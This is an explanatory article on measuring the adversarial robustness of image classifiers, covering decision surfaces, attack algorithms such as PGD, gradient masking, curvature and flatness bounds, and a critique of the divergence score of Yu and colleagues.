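# Smoothness of decision surfaces as a measure of neural network robustness

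## Decision surfaces and the usual ways of measuring robustness

A neural network classifier assigns each input, usually an image, to one of several classes. The classifier is robust if it still gives the right answer when someone alters the input slightly. Ordinary networks are not very robust. A network can classify 90% of its test photographs correctly but fail on almost all of them after changes that a person would not notice. Researchers usually measure robustness by running an attack algorithm, which tries to cause such failures, and counting how many inputs the network still classifies correctly. Some researchers propose measuring the shape of the network's decision surface instead, reasoning that a small change to the input has little effect where the surface is flat, gently curved or otherwise "smooth".

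### Logits and the decision surface

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if a network with three classes (cat, dog and fox) produces logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 for a picture of a cat, softmax gives 78.6% for cat, 17.5% for dog and 3.9% for fox.

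The decision function S is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. With Z for the logits and t for the true class,

$$S(x) = Z_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x).$$

For the cat picture, S is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5, and a positive value means that the prediction is right. If changing a few pixels makes the logits 3.1, 3.1 and 1.2, cat and dog tie and S is zero. The picture then lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. If slight further changes make the logits 2.8, 3.4 and 1.1, S falls to −0.6 and the network predicts "dog".

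The decision surface is the graph of S over the space of inputs. It is like a landscape in which the position on the ground is the image, the height is S, and the shoreline at height zero is the boundary. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so nobody can draw the whole surface. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) drew slices of it by moving the image in small steps along two chosen directions and plotting S at each point of the resulting grid.

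They preferred S to the more familiar cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The loss is nearly flat wherever the network is confident, so large parts of a plot are blank. The loss also has no fixed value at the decision boundary. A tie between cat and dog gives a loss of 0.69 if the probability of fox is close to zero, and 1.10 if fox ties with them.

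The slices came from a network with about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The decision boundary was far from the input image along a random direction but very close along the directions that attacks use, in some cases within one of the 255 brightness steps per pixel. This is why random noise rarely fools a network but a deliberately chosen change of the same size often does.

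### Two measurements

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The size of the change is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 of the brightness range gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Switching one value from fully off to fully on gives 1 in both norms, so this change is smaller in ℓ2 but 32 times larger in ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledged that no such norm matches human perception perfectly, but used them because they were standard in other work.

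Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) define robustness in two ways in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field. The first is the share of inputs the network still classifies correctly after the worst change allowed by a perturbation budget ε, which limits the size of the change. In practice, researchers report accuracy under attack, the share still classified correctly after one particular attack. The second is the average distance to the boundary, where the distance for one input is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. According to Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, the difference between the two is that the second does not depend on ε.

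A correctly classified input withstands every attack of budget ε exactly when its distance to the decision boundary exceeds ε. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that withstand every such attack, therefore starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε equals the mean distance to the boundary, if inputs misclassified without an attack count as having distance zero.

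A single point on that curve can be misleading, because the ranking of two networks can depend on the budget. Suppose network A has distances of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.08 on four test images, and network B has 0, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025. At a budget of 0.02, B scores 75% and A scores 50%. At 0.04, A scores 25% and B scores 0%. A also has the larger mean distance, 0.030 against 0.019.

### How the attacks search

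Nobody can check every point within a budget, so attacks follow gradients. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and computes how the cross-entropy loss would respond to each pixel. It moves every pixel a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, then pulls the image back if it has left the budget, and repeats:

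$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^k)\right).$$

Here L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π pulls the change back within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. For an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks the whole change until its length is at most ε (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes a single full-size step instead of repeating the process.

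Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change to the input that succeeds. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until the attack succeeds, and it sets the weight between the two by repeated trials. The penalty uses differences between logits. If the attacker accepts any wrong class, the penalty is the decision function S, cut off at zero. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy. Other researchers often use the logit-difference loss in PGD with a fixed limit on the size of the change, as Mądry and colleagues did.

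Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence, training the network on adversarial examples made against its current weights. An inner loop searches for the change to the input that raises the loss most, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input.

### What a failed attack proves

If an attack fools the network with a change of size r, then r is a proven upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If the attack finds nothing within r, the boundary may still be closer than that, because gradient search is local and can get stuck. A guarantee needs a lower bound, meaning a proof that no point within r crosses the boundary. Accuracy under attack is likewise only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. The field still uses this distinction, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) sorts defences into empirical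 ones and certified ones, which come with a radius that provably contains no adversarial example.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far the upper bounds are from the true minimum for one very small network, with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They used a solver that takes a network, an image and a radius, and either proves that no adversarial example exists within the radius or returns one. They found the true minimum by repeating this with ever closer radii. The solver finished 38 of 90 tasks (ten images, nine wrong labels each) in the ℓ∞ norm. On those 38, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.042, compared with a true minimum of 0.038.

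The average error of about 12% is fairly small, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best attack's result because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. At the time, exact proofs of this kind worked only for networks of up to a few hundred nodes, and in 2020 Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still described verification as computationally demanding.

That error applies to networks whose gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples. In a model with gradient masking, the gradients are useless for this even though adversarial examples still exist. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). An easy way to produce the effect is to multiply all logits by 100. The cat picture from above then has logits of 400, 250 and 100. Every prediction stays the same, so the decision boundary does not move. But the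 probability of "dog" is now about 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The gradient of S becomes 100 times larger but keeps its direction.

Defensive distillation, a training method that divides the logits by a constant while the network learns, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later reached a 100% success rate against it with new attacks.

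Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that seven of nine defences from a single conference also relied on masked gradients. The masking came from operations without a usable derivative, from randomness, or from very deep computation. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed signs that a defence may be masking gradients: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attack without access to gradients beats one that has it, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient search missed, or an attack allowed perturbations of any size fails to reach 100% success. They point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack refutes the defence.

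Adversarial training with PGD showed none of these symptoms. Carlini and colleagues proved that it raised the true minimum adversarial change for their small network by a factor of 4.2 on the tasks the solver finished. So accuracy under attack does reflect real robustness, at least when the gradients are usable.

### The complaint, and four meanings of "smooth"

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, argue for a different kind of score because the usual one, accuracy under attack, is "highly affected by the attack specifications". Their experiments support this, as do those of Mądry and colleagues and of Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. Each row below shows two scores for one network at the same budget.

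| Network | Weaker test | Stronger test | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.6% (FGSM) | 89.3% (PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts) | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 56.1% (FGSM) | 45.8% (PGD, 20 steps) | Mądry and colleagues |
| ImageNet (large photographs), adversarial training | 45.7% (PGD, 30 steps) | 12.5% (Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps) | Yu and colleagues |
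| MNIST, defensive distillation | 97.1% (PGD, 30 steps) | 0.0% (Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps) | Yu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, trained on FGSM examples only | 77.0% (FGSM) | 0.0% (PGD, 25 steps) | Gomes |

The accuracy lost to the stronger attack is tolerable in the first two rows. In the last two, the loss is so large that anyone who ran only the weaker attack would have badly overestimated robustness. The bottom row should also raise suspicion because the network did better under the one-step attack than on unaltered images, of which it classified only 71% correctly.

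Results can differ widely even between implementations of the same attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of published attacks, limiting each to 2,000 passes through the network. It scored each by how close its curve of accuracy against perturbation size came to the best curve from all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), the original code of APGD, a version of PGD with an automatic step size, scored 90.9%. The implementation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which by default made five random starts instead of one, ran out of passes and scored about 26%.

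On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36% in ℓ2 and 39% in ℓ∞, while a reimplementation that used a loss based on logit differences instead of cross-entropy scored 96% and 97%. No attack reached 100%.

Better practice has reduced the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, gave lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by over 10 points. But accuracy under PGD remains a standard benchmark, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes such evaluations as particularly sensitive to configuration and implementation. Measuring distance to the boundary instead avoids the choice of budget but still requires choosing an attack.

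Hence the wish for a number that belongs to the network alone. The proposals all go by the name of smoothness, and they mean four different things by it:

- Low slope means that the gradient of S with respect to the input has a small norm, so that a small step changes S only a little.
- Low curvature of the decision function means that the slope itself changes slowly from point to point, which shows as small eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of S.
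- Low boundary curvature means that the decision boundary, taken as a surface in input space, bends only gently.
- Stable output means that no change within the budget moves the network's output far from what it was, which is the quantity behind the divergence score of Yu and colleagues.

These properties don't always occur together. A linear two-class classifier has zero curvature of both kinds, however steep it is, but its boundary can still lie very close to the data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn in a footnote that curved boundaries are not necessarily easier to attack than flat ones, because an input's distance to the boundary determines how easily an attack can change its classification.

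## How slope, curvature and distance to the boundary are related

A prediction is safe within some radius of the input if the decision function S stays positive everywhere within that radius. How far from the input S can first reach zero depends on its value at the input (the margin, γ), its slope there, and how fast that slope can grow nearby (the curvature). Low slope and low curvature therefore help, but neither is very informative about robustness unless the margin is also known.

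### From slope and curvature to a safe radius

If the slope is at most L everywhere within a distance R of the input, a change of length r < R lowers S by at most Lr. The prediction therefore stays the same if r is also less than γ/L. For example, with a margin γ of 1, a maximum slope L of 2 and R of at least 0.5, no change shorter than 0.5 alters the prediction.

This bound depends on the steepest point in the region, which may be some distance from the input. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived another bound from the slope at the input and the largest curvature nearby. (CLEVER is an earlier score based on slope.) They compare the true class with one rival class at a time, because S has a kink wherever the strongest rival changes. The safe radius is the smallest one found across all rivals.

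For one rival, let S be the difference between the two logits. Taylor's theorem gives

$$S(x+\delta) = S(x) + \nabla S(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where H is the Hessian at some point between x and x + δ. Let r be the ℓ2 length of δ, b the slope at x, and a the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian anywhere within R. The linear term is then at least −br, and the quadratic term is at least −ar²/2. So

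$$S(x+\delta) \ge \gamma - br - \tfrac{1}{2}ar^2.$$

The right-hand side falls to zero at

$$r = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a},$$

and no shorter change can alter the prediction, provided that r is no larger than R. As a tends to zero, the formula tends to γ/b. Some values for a margin of 1:

| Slope b | Curvature a | Safe radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | close to 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.449 |
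| 2 | 4 | 0.366 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.707 |

In these examples, doubling the slope shrinks the radius more than raising the curvature from 0 to 4 does. In the last row, the slope at the input is zero, so only the curvature limits the radius.

The formula assumes that the surface bends downwards at the maximum rate. Along a line with γ = 1, b = 2 and a = 4, downward bending gives S = 1 − 2s − 2s² at distance s, so S reaches zero at s ≈ 0.366. Upward bending of the same strength gives S = 1 − 2s + 2s², which never reaches zero. A score that uses the absolute size of the curvature is the same in both cases.

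An upper bound on the distance is also useful because it limits how far the safe radius can fall below the true distance. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) derived lower and upper bounds for the cross-entropy loss, where γ is the rise in loss needed to change the prediction. Their lower bound has the same form as the formula above. Their upper bound replaces b with the gradient's component along the direction of greatest curvature, so the two bounds coincide when the gradient lies in that direction.

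On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the two directions was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. Two random directions would have an alignment of about 0.02. With γ = 1, b = 2 and a = 4, the distance is between 0.366 and 0.524 for an alignment of 0.43, and between 0.366 and 0.388 for 0.90. These bounds assume that the loss is exactly quadratic near the input, so they aren't guaranteed to hold for the real network.

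The fine-tuning also sharply lowered the curvature of the loss. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 56.9% under 20-step PGD and from 38.0% to 61.0% under one-step FGSM, so the gap between the two attacks shrank from about 38 points to 4. Lower curvature would explain the smaller gap, because on a nearly linear surface the gradient at the input already points in almost the best direction and further steps gain little. But the comparison doesn't isolate curvature, because fine-tuning can change slopes and margins too.

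Weng and colleagues estimated the safe radius for a seven-layer network with smooth (tanh) activations by sampling points around each image. When the rival was the least likely class, the average radius was 0.057 using maximum slope and 0.051 using slope plus curvature, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a change of 0.310. When the rival was the runner-up class, the version with curvature gave the larger radius for 82% of images, so neither version is always better. Both average radii for the least likely class are less than a fifth of the change the attack needed, so the true distance could lie anywhere in a wide range.

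Most image classifiers use ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the Hessian of its logits is zero except at the kinks, where it does not exist. Any score based on the Hessian therefore misses the changes in slope at the kinks. Setting a = 0 in the formula would give a radius of γ/b, which is not a valid guarantee because the slope can jump at the next kink. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measured how much the gradient changes over a step of finite length. This "curvature" is more relevant to attacks, but it depends on the length of the step.

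### Smooth but vulnerable, rough but safe

The linear two-class classifier of the previous section shows that smoothness is not sufficient for robustness. It has no curvature of either kind, and the distance to its boundary is exactly γ/b. If the slope is 1 and the margin of an image is 0.001, a change of length 0.001 is enough to reach the boundary. Dividing all logits by 1,000 reduces the slope to 0.001, so small changes to the input hardly affect the output probabilities and the classifier is smooth in all four senses. But the margin shrinks by the same factor, so the image is still 0.001 from the boundary.

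Smoothness isn't necessary for robustness either. Take a decision function of one variable, S(x) = 10 + sin(100x). Its slope reaches 100 and its curvature reaches 10,000, but S never falls below 9, so there is no decision boundary. Yet the second-order formula at x = 0 gives a safe radius of only 0.036. Similarly, if a boundary is jagged but its nearest point is 5 units from the data, an attacker who can move an input by at most 1 unit can't reach it.

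A more practical difficulty is that slope changes when the logits are rescaled. Multiplying all logits by ten doesn't move the boundary, but it multiplies the margin, the slope and the curvature by ten. In the second row of the table, the values become γ = 10, b = 20 and a = 10, and the radius is still 0.449. Slope alone would make the rescaled network look ten times less robust. The radius depends on the ratios of margin to slope and of curvature to slope, which rescaling doesn't change.

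Larger logits have the opposite effect on the cross-entropy loss, flattening it around a confident prediction. A score based on the slope of S would therefore make the rescaled network look less robust, and a score based on the slope of the loss would usually make it look more robust, though the two networks are equally robust. This is the gradient masking described in the previous section, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small loss gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

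The curvature of a single logit can also be misleading, because adding the same highly curved function to every logit cancels in S and changes no prediction. The bound in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) therefore uses the Hessian of the margin function, which is unaffected by curvature that all logits share.

### The 2018 indicator

Yu and colleagues turned this kind of expansion into a score in their 2018 paper. Write J for the gradient of S (they call it the Jacobian), λᵢ for the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and yᵢ for the components of the change δ along the Hessian's eigenvectors. Their bound on the change in S is

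$$\left|J\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta\right| \le \sum_i |J_i||\delta_i| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\lambda_i|\,y_i^2.$$

If the right-hand side stays below the margin for every change within the budget, no such change alters the prediction, at least to the accuracy of the expansion. They concluded that small gradient entries and small eigenvalues make a network robust, and defined their indicator as the average magnitude of these entries and eigenvalues.

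The bound compares slope and curvature with the margin, but the indicator omits the margin. The indicator is therefore subject to the rescaling problem. It also penalises changes that would raise S, even though these changes are harmless.

The indicator was tested on 100 randomly chosen test images, using two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and the other adversarially. The table shows accuracy under attack for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

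| | Normal training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.0% | about 88% |
| Gradient, average ℓ1 norm | about 500 | about 50 |
| Hessian, average ℓ1 norm | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| Gradient entries near zero | 1.1% | 54.0% |
| Hessian eigenvalues near zero | 65.6% | 97.1% |

The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is the right measure of slope for an ℓ∞ budget, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.3 can lower the linear part of S by 0.3 times that norm. This product is about 150 for the normal network and 15 for the robust one, so the bound could guarantee a typical prediction only if the prediction's margin exceeded that amount. Yu and colleagues did not report the margins, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold difference in slope reflects robustness rather than the scale of the logits. The Hessian figures are even harder to interpret, because the exact Hessian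 of S would be zero for a ReLU network.

The result is in the direction the theory predicts. But it compares only two networks, at opposite extremes, and almost any property that adversarial training changes would also differ between them. A useful score also has to rank networks that are closer in robustness.

### Flatness in weight space is a different property

The loss depends on the network's weights as well as its input. Training has reached a "flat minimum" if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Many researchers associate flat minima with good accuracy on new data, but a flat minimum does not guarantee robustness to changes in the input.

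Yu and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same ResNet design, each with about 90% accuracy on unperturbed images. Under attack with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the normally trained network and 44.71% for the adversarially trained one. Plots of the loss against changes in the weights showed a wide, flat minimum for both networks, but plots against changes in the input showed a narrow valley for the normally trained network and a wide one for the adversarially trained network. The comparison shows that a flat minimum in the weights doesn't guarantee robustness, but two networks are too few to show that flatness and robustness are unrelated.

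There is in fact a link. If a linear model multiplies its input by a weight matrix, then for any one input, a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to the weights. *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives an approximate conversion for nonlinear networks:

$$r \approx \frac{L_w}{L_x}\,\rho.$$

Here ρ is a radius in weight space, r is the radius in input space that allows the same rise in loss, and L_w and L_x are upper bounds on how fast the logits change with the weights and with the input. Suppose two networks both have ρ = 0.1 and L_w = 5. If L_x is 5 for the first and 50 for the second, then r is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Converting ρ to r requires the slope with respect to the input, which a weight-space measure was supposed to replace.

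Weight-space flatness also depends on how the network is parameterized. Multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing those of the next layer by ten leaves the network's function unchanged (ignoring bias terms), but makes the loss ten times more sensitive to a given change in the second layer's weights. *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) cites this dependence as a reason to measure sharpness in input space, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the learned function instead of always preferring flat minima.

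An earlier study, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), argues that flatness of the ordinary loss "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness". It measures how much the loss on adversarial examples rises when the weights are changed, with the size of the changes scaled to each layer. Flatness by this measure declined as adversarially trained networks began to overfit. Computing the measure requires an attack to produce the adversarial examples, so it can't replace attacks.

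The most detailed theory comes from Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They study the last layer, which multiplies a vector of features φ by weights w to produce the logits. Their measure of sharpness for one input is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2 \sum_j \hat{y}_j(1-\hat{y}_j),$$

where ŷⱼ is the probability of class j. They derived a limit on how much the loss can rise near an input when κ is small, and concluded that "flatness implies local but not global adversarial robustness".

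The sum in κ is close to zero whenever the network is confident, so larger logits can make κ tiny. The cat picture from the previous section has logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten raises the logits to 40, 25 and 10 without moving the boundary. This multiplies ‖w‖² by 100 but divides the sum by more than 500,000, so κ falls by a factor of over 5,000.

Walter and colleagues tested this rescaling by multiplying the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50 and following the loss along the path of a weak attack. With large factors, the loss stayed almost constant for much of the path, then rose sharply at a point that varied from image to image. Although the loss really was flat before that point, the same attacked images fool the network at every scale, because rescaling changes no predictions.

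They also measured κ along the path of a stronger attack. It rose at first, peaked at the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, and then fell almost to zero as the image moved deep into the wrong class. They call these flat regions of confident error the "Uncanny Valley". Flatness at a single point is therefore not enough to tell a safe, correct prediction from a confident mistake.

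*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) showed that even the local guarantee wrongly drops the slope term. At the end of training, the gradient of the average loss is zero, but the gradients for individual examples can still be large and cancel out. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1, and the labels 1, 1 and 0. The best possible model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for a class-1 example by 0.00232, over 210 times the 0.000011 that the published bound allows.

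Opazo's repaired bound restores the slope term and gives the second-order radius derived above, with the permitted rise in loss in place of the margin. In the counterexample, for a permitted rise of 0.0001, the original formula gives a radius of 0.030 and the repaired one gives 0.00043.

The error also matters for real networks. When Opazo changed the features of test images in five CIFAR-10 ResNets by a thousandth of their length, in the direction in which the loss changes fastest, the missing slope term was typically about ten times the curvature term. So a flat minimum is good evidence of local stability only if the slope at the individual input is also small.

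### Boundary curvature and random noise

Low curvature of the boundary itself has a proven consequence, but it concerns random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, defined the curvature of the boundary between two classes using balls. Each point on the boundary has two balls, one on each side, which are the largest that touch the boundary there without crossing it. The smaller of the two gives the radius at that point. The curvature κ (not the sharpness κ of Walter and colleagues) is one divided by the smallest of these radii along the whole boundary. It is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R.

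Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance D from an image with d coordinates. The shortest way across is perpendicular to the boundary. A random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, because only about 1/√d of a random step's length lies along any given direction. Random noise must therefore be about √d·D long to cross the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so if an attack needs a change of length 0.1, random noise needs a length of about 5.5. This explains why Yu and colleagues found the boundary far away in random directions and very close in attack directions.

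Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. The attacker then needs a change of length about √(d/m) times D. If m is 1% of d, this is ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see. They demonstrated this by combining faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" into a perturbation that made a network label an image "pineapple" without visibly altering it.

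For curved boundaries, they proved that the same relation holds up to constant factors if κD is at most about 0.2 m/d. This condition is strict, because for a single random direction on CIFAR-10 the boundary's radius of curvature would have to be at least 15,000 times D.

They tested the condition's consequence rather than the condition itself, because κ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The tests covered four networks, with 1,000 images for each. The measured lengths were on average within 10% of the √(d/m) prediction, even when m was only 1% of d. Two-dimensional slices also showed nearly flat boundaries, except where the boundaries with different classes meet.

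The result determines the ratio between robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks, but not D itself. Two networks with equally flat boundaries have the same ratio, even if one boundary is a hundred times closer to the data. The networks studied were easy to attack even though their boundaries appeared nearly flat.

### How much data lies near the boundary

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) connect boundary geometry to error under attack more directly in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. For two classes, they define a classifier's boundary susceptibility as the probability that a random input has a differently classified point within the attack radius r. A classifier's excess error is the difference between its error and the lowest error any classifier could achieve without attacks. Its excess error under attack is at most the sum of its excess error without attacks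 and its susceptibility, and at least half that sum. For example, if the excess without attacks is 1% and the susceptibility is 9%, the excess under attack is between 5% and 10%.

This holds for every classifier and every data distribution. It doesn't include the curvature of the boundary, so a winding boundary reduces robustness only by bringing more of the data within reach of an attack.

The analysis also shows when a classifier should ignore detail in the data. Here, "smooth" describes the true probability of class 1 as a function of the input, not a network. A smoothness exponent β of 1 or less means that this probability changes between two inputs by at most a constant times their distance to the power β. Suppose the probability dips below one half on a narrow interval of width h. Following the dip adds two boundary points and makes a share of inputs proportional to r susceptible, while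 ignoring it raises the classification error by about h to the power β + 1.

Ignoring the dip is better than following it when its width h is below about r^(1/(β + 1)), where r is the attack radius. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.1, so it can be better to smooth over details up to about ten times as wide as the attack radius.

How much an attack must cost in the worst case also depends on how many inputs are ambiguous. Let the share of inputs whose true probability is within t of one half grow at most like t to the power α. When αβ is below 1, Zhang and colleagues proved that the unavoidable cost of attacks grows like

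$$r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

When αβ is above 1, the added error grows in proportion to the attack radius r. With β = 1 and α = 1/2, the exponent of r is 0.75, so making the radius ten times smaller reduces the added error only by a factor of 5.6. More training data cannot remove this error, because it remains even when the distribution is fully known. If the smoothness differs between directions, the exponent depends only on the least smooth one.

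Some of the robustness requires giving up ordinary accuracy. For β = 1, α = 1/2, a single input variable and an attack radius of n to the power −1/2, where n is the number of training examples, the best achievable excess error under attack shrinks like n to the power −3/8. For classifiers that also achieve the best rate without an attack, it shrinks no faster than n to the power −1/3. With a million examples, the two rates differ by a factor of about 1.8, ignoring constants.

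In a simulation with 400 examples, Zhang and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing by either ordinary validation error or validation error under attack. As the attack radius grew, susceptibility rose sharply for the classifiers chosen by ordinary error. Those chosen by error under attack stayed much less susceptible, and their ordinary error rose only modestly.

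## The divergence score of Yu and colleagues

The 2018 indicator used derivatives only at the image itself. At the 2019 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Yu and colleagues proposed a score that covers the whole region within the perturbation budget. This divergence score, ψ, is one divided by the largest change in the network's normalised output that a search finds in that region. A high ψ means the output is stable.

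Buzhinsky and colleagues described the score as "rewarding models with smooth decision surfaces", which is accurate if "smooth" means stable output. They also credited Yu and colleagues with noting that robust models have smooth decision boundaries, but ψ does not measure how sharply a boundary bends.

### From plateaus to a formula

The idea came from plots of the decision function S around single images. As in 2018, Yu and colleagues compared a normally trained network with an adversarially trained one on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They used networks that Mądry's group had released for public attack challenges.

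For the normally trained networks, the image sat on a sharp peak, and S dropped below zero after a small step in an attack direction. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, the image sat on a high plateau, where S stayed positive and almost constant until the change reached about 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, the limit used in training. The CIFAR-10 plots looked similar. Plots for three ResNet18 networks, with accuracies under attack of 0.0%, 18.7% and 44.3%, showed smoother surfaces at higher accuracies.

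In the conference version, Yu and colleagues printed an accuracy under attack of 96.8% beside the plot for the robust MNIST network. In 2018, they had reported about 88% for what appears to be the same network and budget, so the 96.8% presumably comes from a weaker attack. Their plots are therefore an example of the problem they wanted to solve.

A plot covers only two directions around one image, and an MNIST image has 784 coordinates. Yu and colleagues therefore defined a score over all directions:

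$$\psi(x) = \frac{1}{\max_{\delta} D_{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(x+\delta)\big)}, \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The maximum runs over all changes δ within the budget. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit.

P is not the softmax output. To get P, one divides every logit by the largest absolute logit, adds 1, and divides the results by their sum:

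$$\tilde F_i = \frac{Z_i}{\max_j |Z_j|} + 1, \qquad P_i = \frac{\tilde F_i}{\sum_j \tilde F_j}.$$

For the cat picture from the first section, with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the middle step gives 2, 1.625 and 1.25. The normalised probabilities are then 41.0% for cat, 33.3% for dog and 25.6% for fox. These are much more even than the softmax probabilities, where cat had 78.6%. The altered picture that the network classifies as a dog has logits of 2.8, 3.4 and 1.1, and normalised probabilities of 35.4%, 38.9% and 25.7%. The divergence between the two pictures' normalised probabilities is 0.0083. If no other change within the budget produces a larger divergence, ψ is 120.

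### Stable is not the same as right

In a robust network, the plateau around an image is both flat and high, but ψ measures only its flatness. Like the 2018 indicator, the score omits the margin and counts harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

Suppose that the largest change for the cat picture instead makes the logits 4.0, 0 and 1.0. S rises from 1.5 to 3.0, so the network is now more confident in the right answer. But the divergence is 0.025, so ψ is only 41, about a third of the 120 for the network that an attacker can fool.

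With the margin, ψ could provide a guarantee. The prediction can change only if the output reaches a tie, and the smallest divergence that produces a tie depends on the two largest normalised probabilities, p₁ and p₂:

$$D_{\text{tie}} = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{m} + p_2 \ln\frac{p_2}{m}, \qquad m = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}.$$

For the cat picture this is about 0.004, so a true ψ above 251 would prove the prediction safe. For an image with logits of 10, 0 and 0, a ψ above 24 would be enough. A ψ of 100 would therefore prove the prediction safe for the second image but not for the cat picture. Yu and colleagues did not use such a threshold, and averaging ψ over many images loses the information about which predictions meet it.

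ψ doesn't use the true label either. A network that gives the same output for every input has a maximum divergence of zero, so its ψ is infinite, although on ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. Its accuracy under attack would also be 10%, which makes it obvious that the network is useless. Yu and colleagues did not list accuracy on unaltered images beside their scores, so a reader can't check how much accuracy was lost in exchange for stability.

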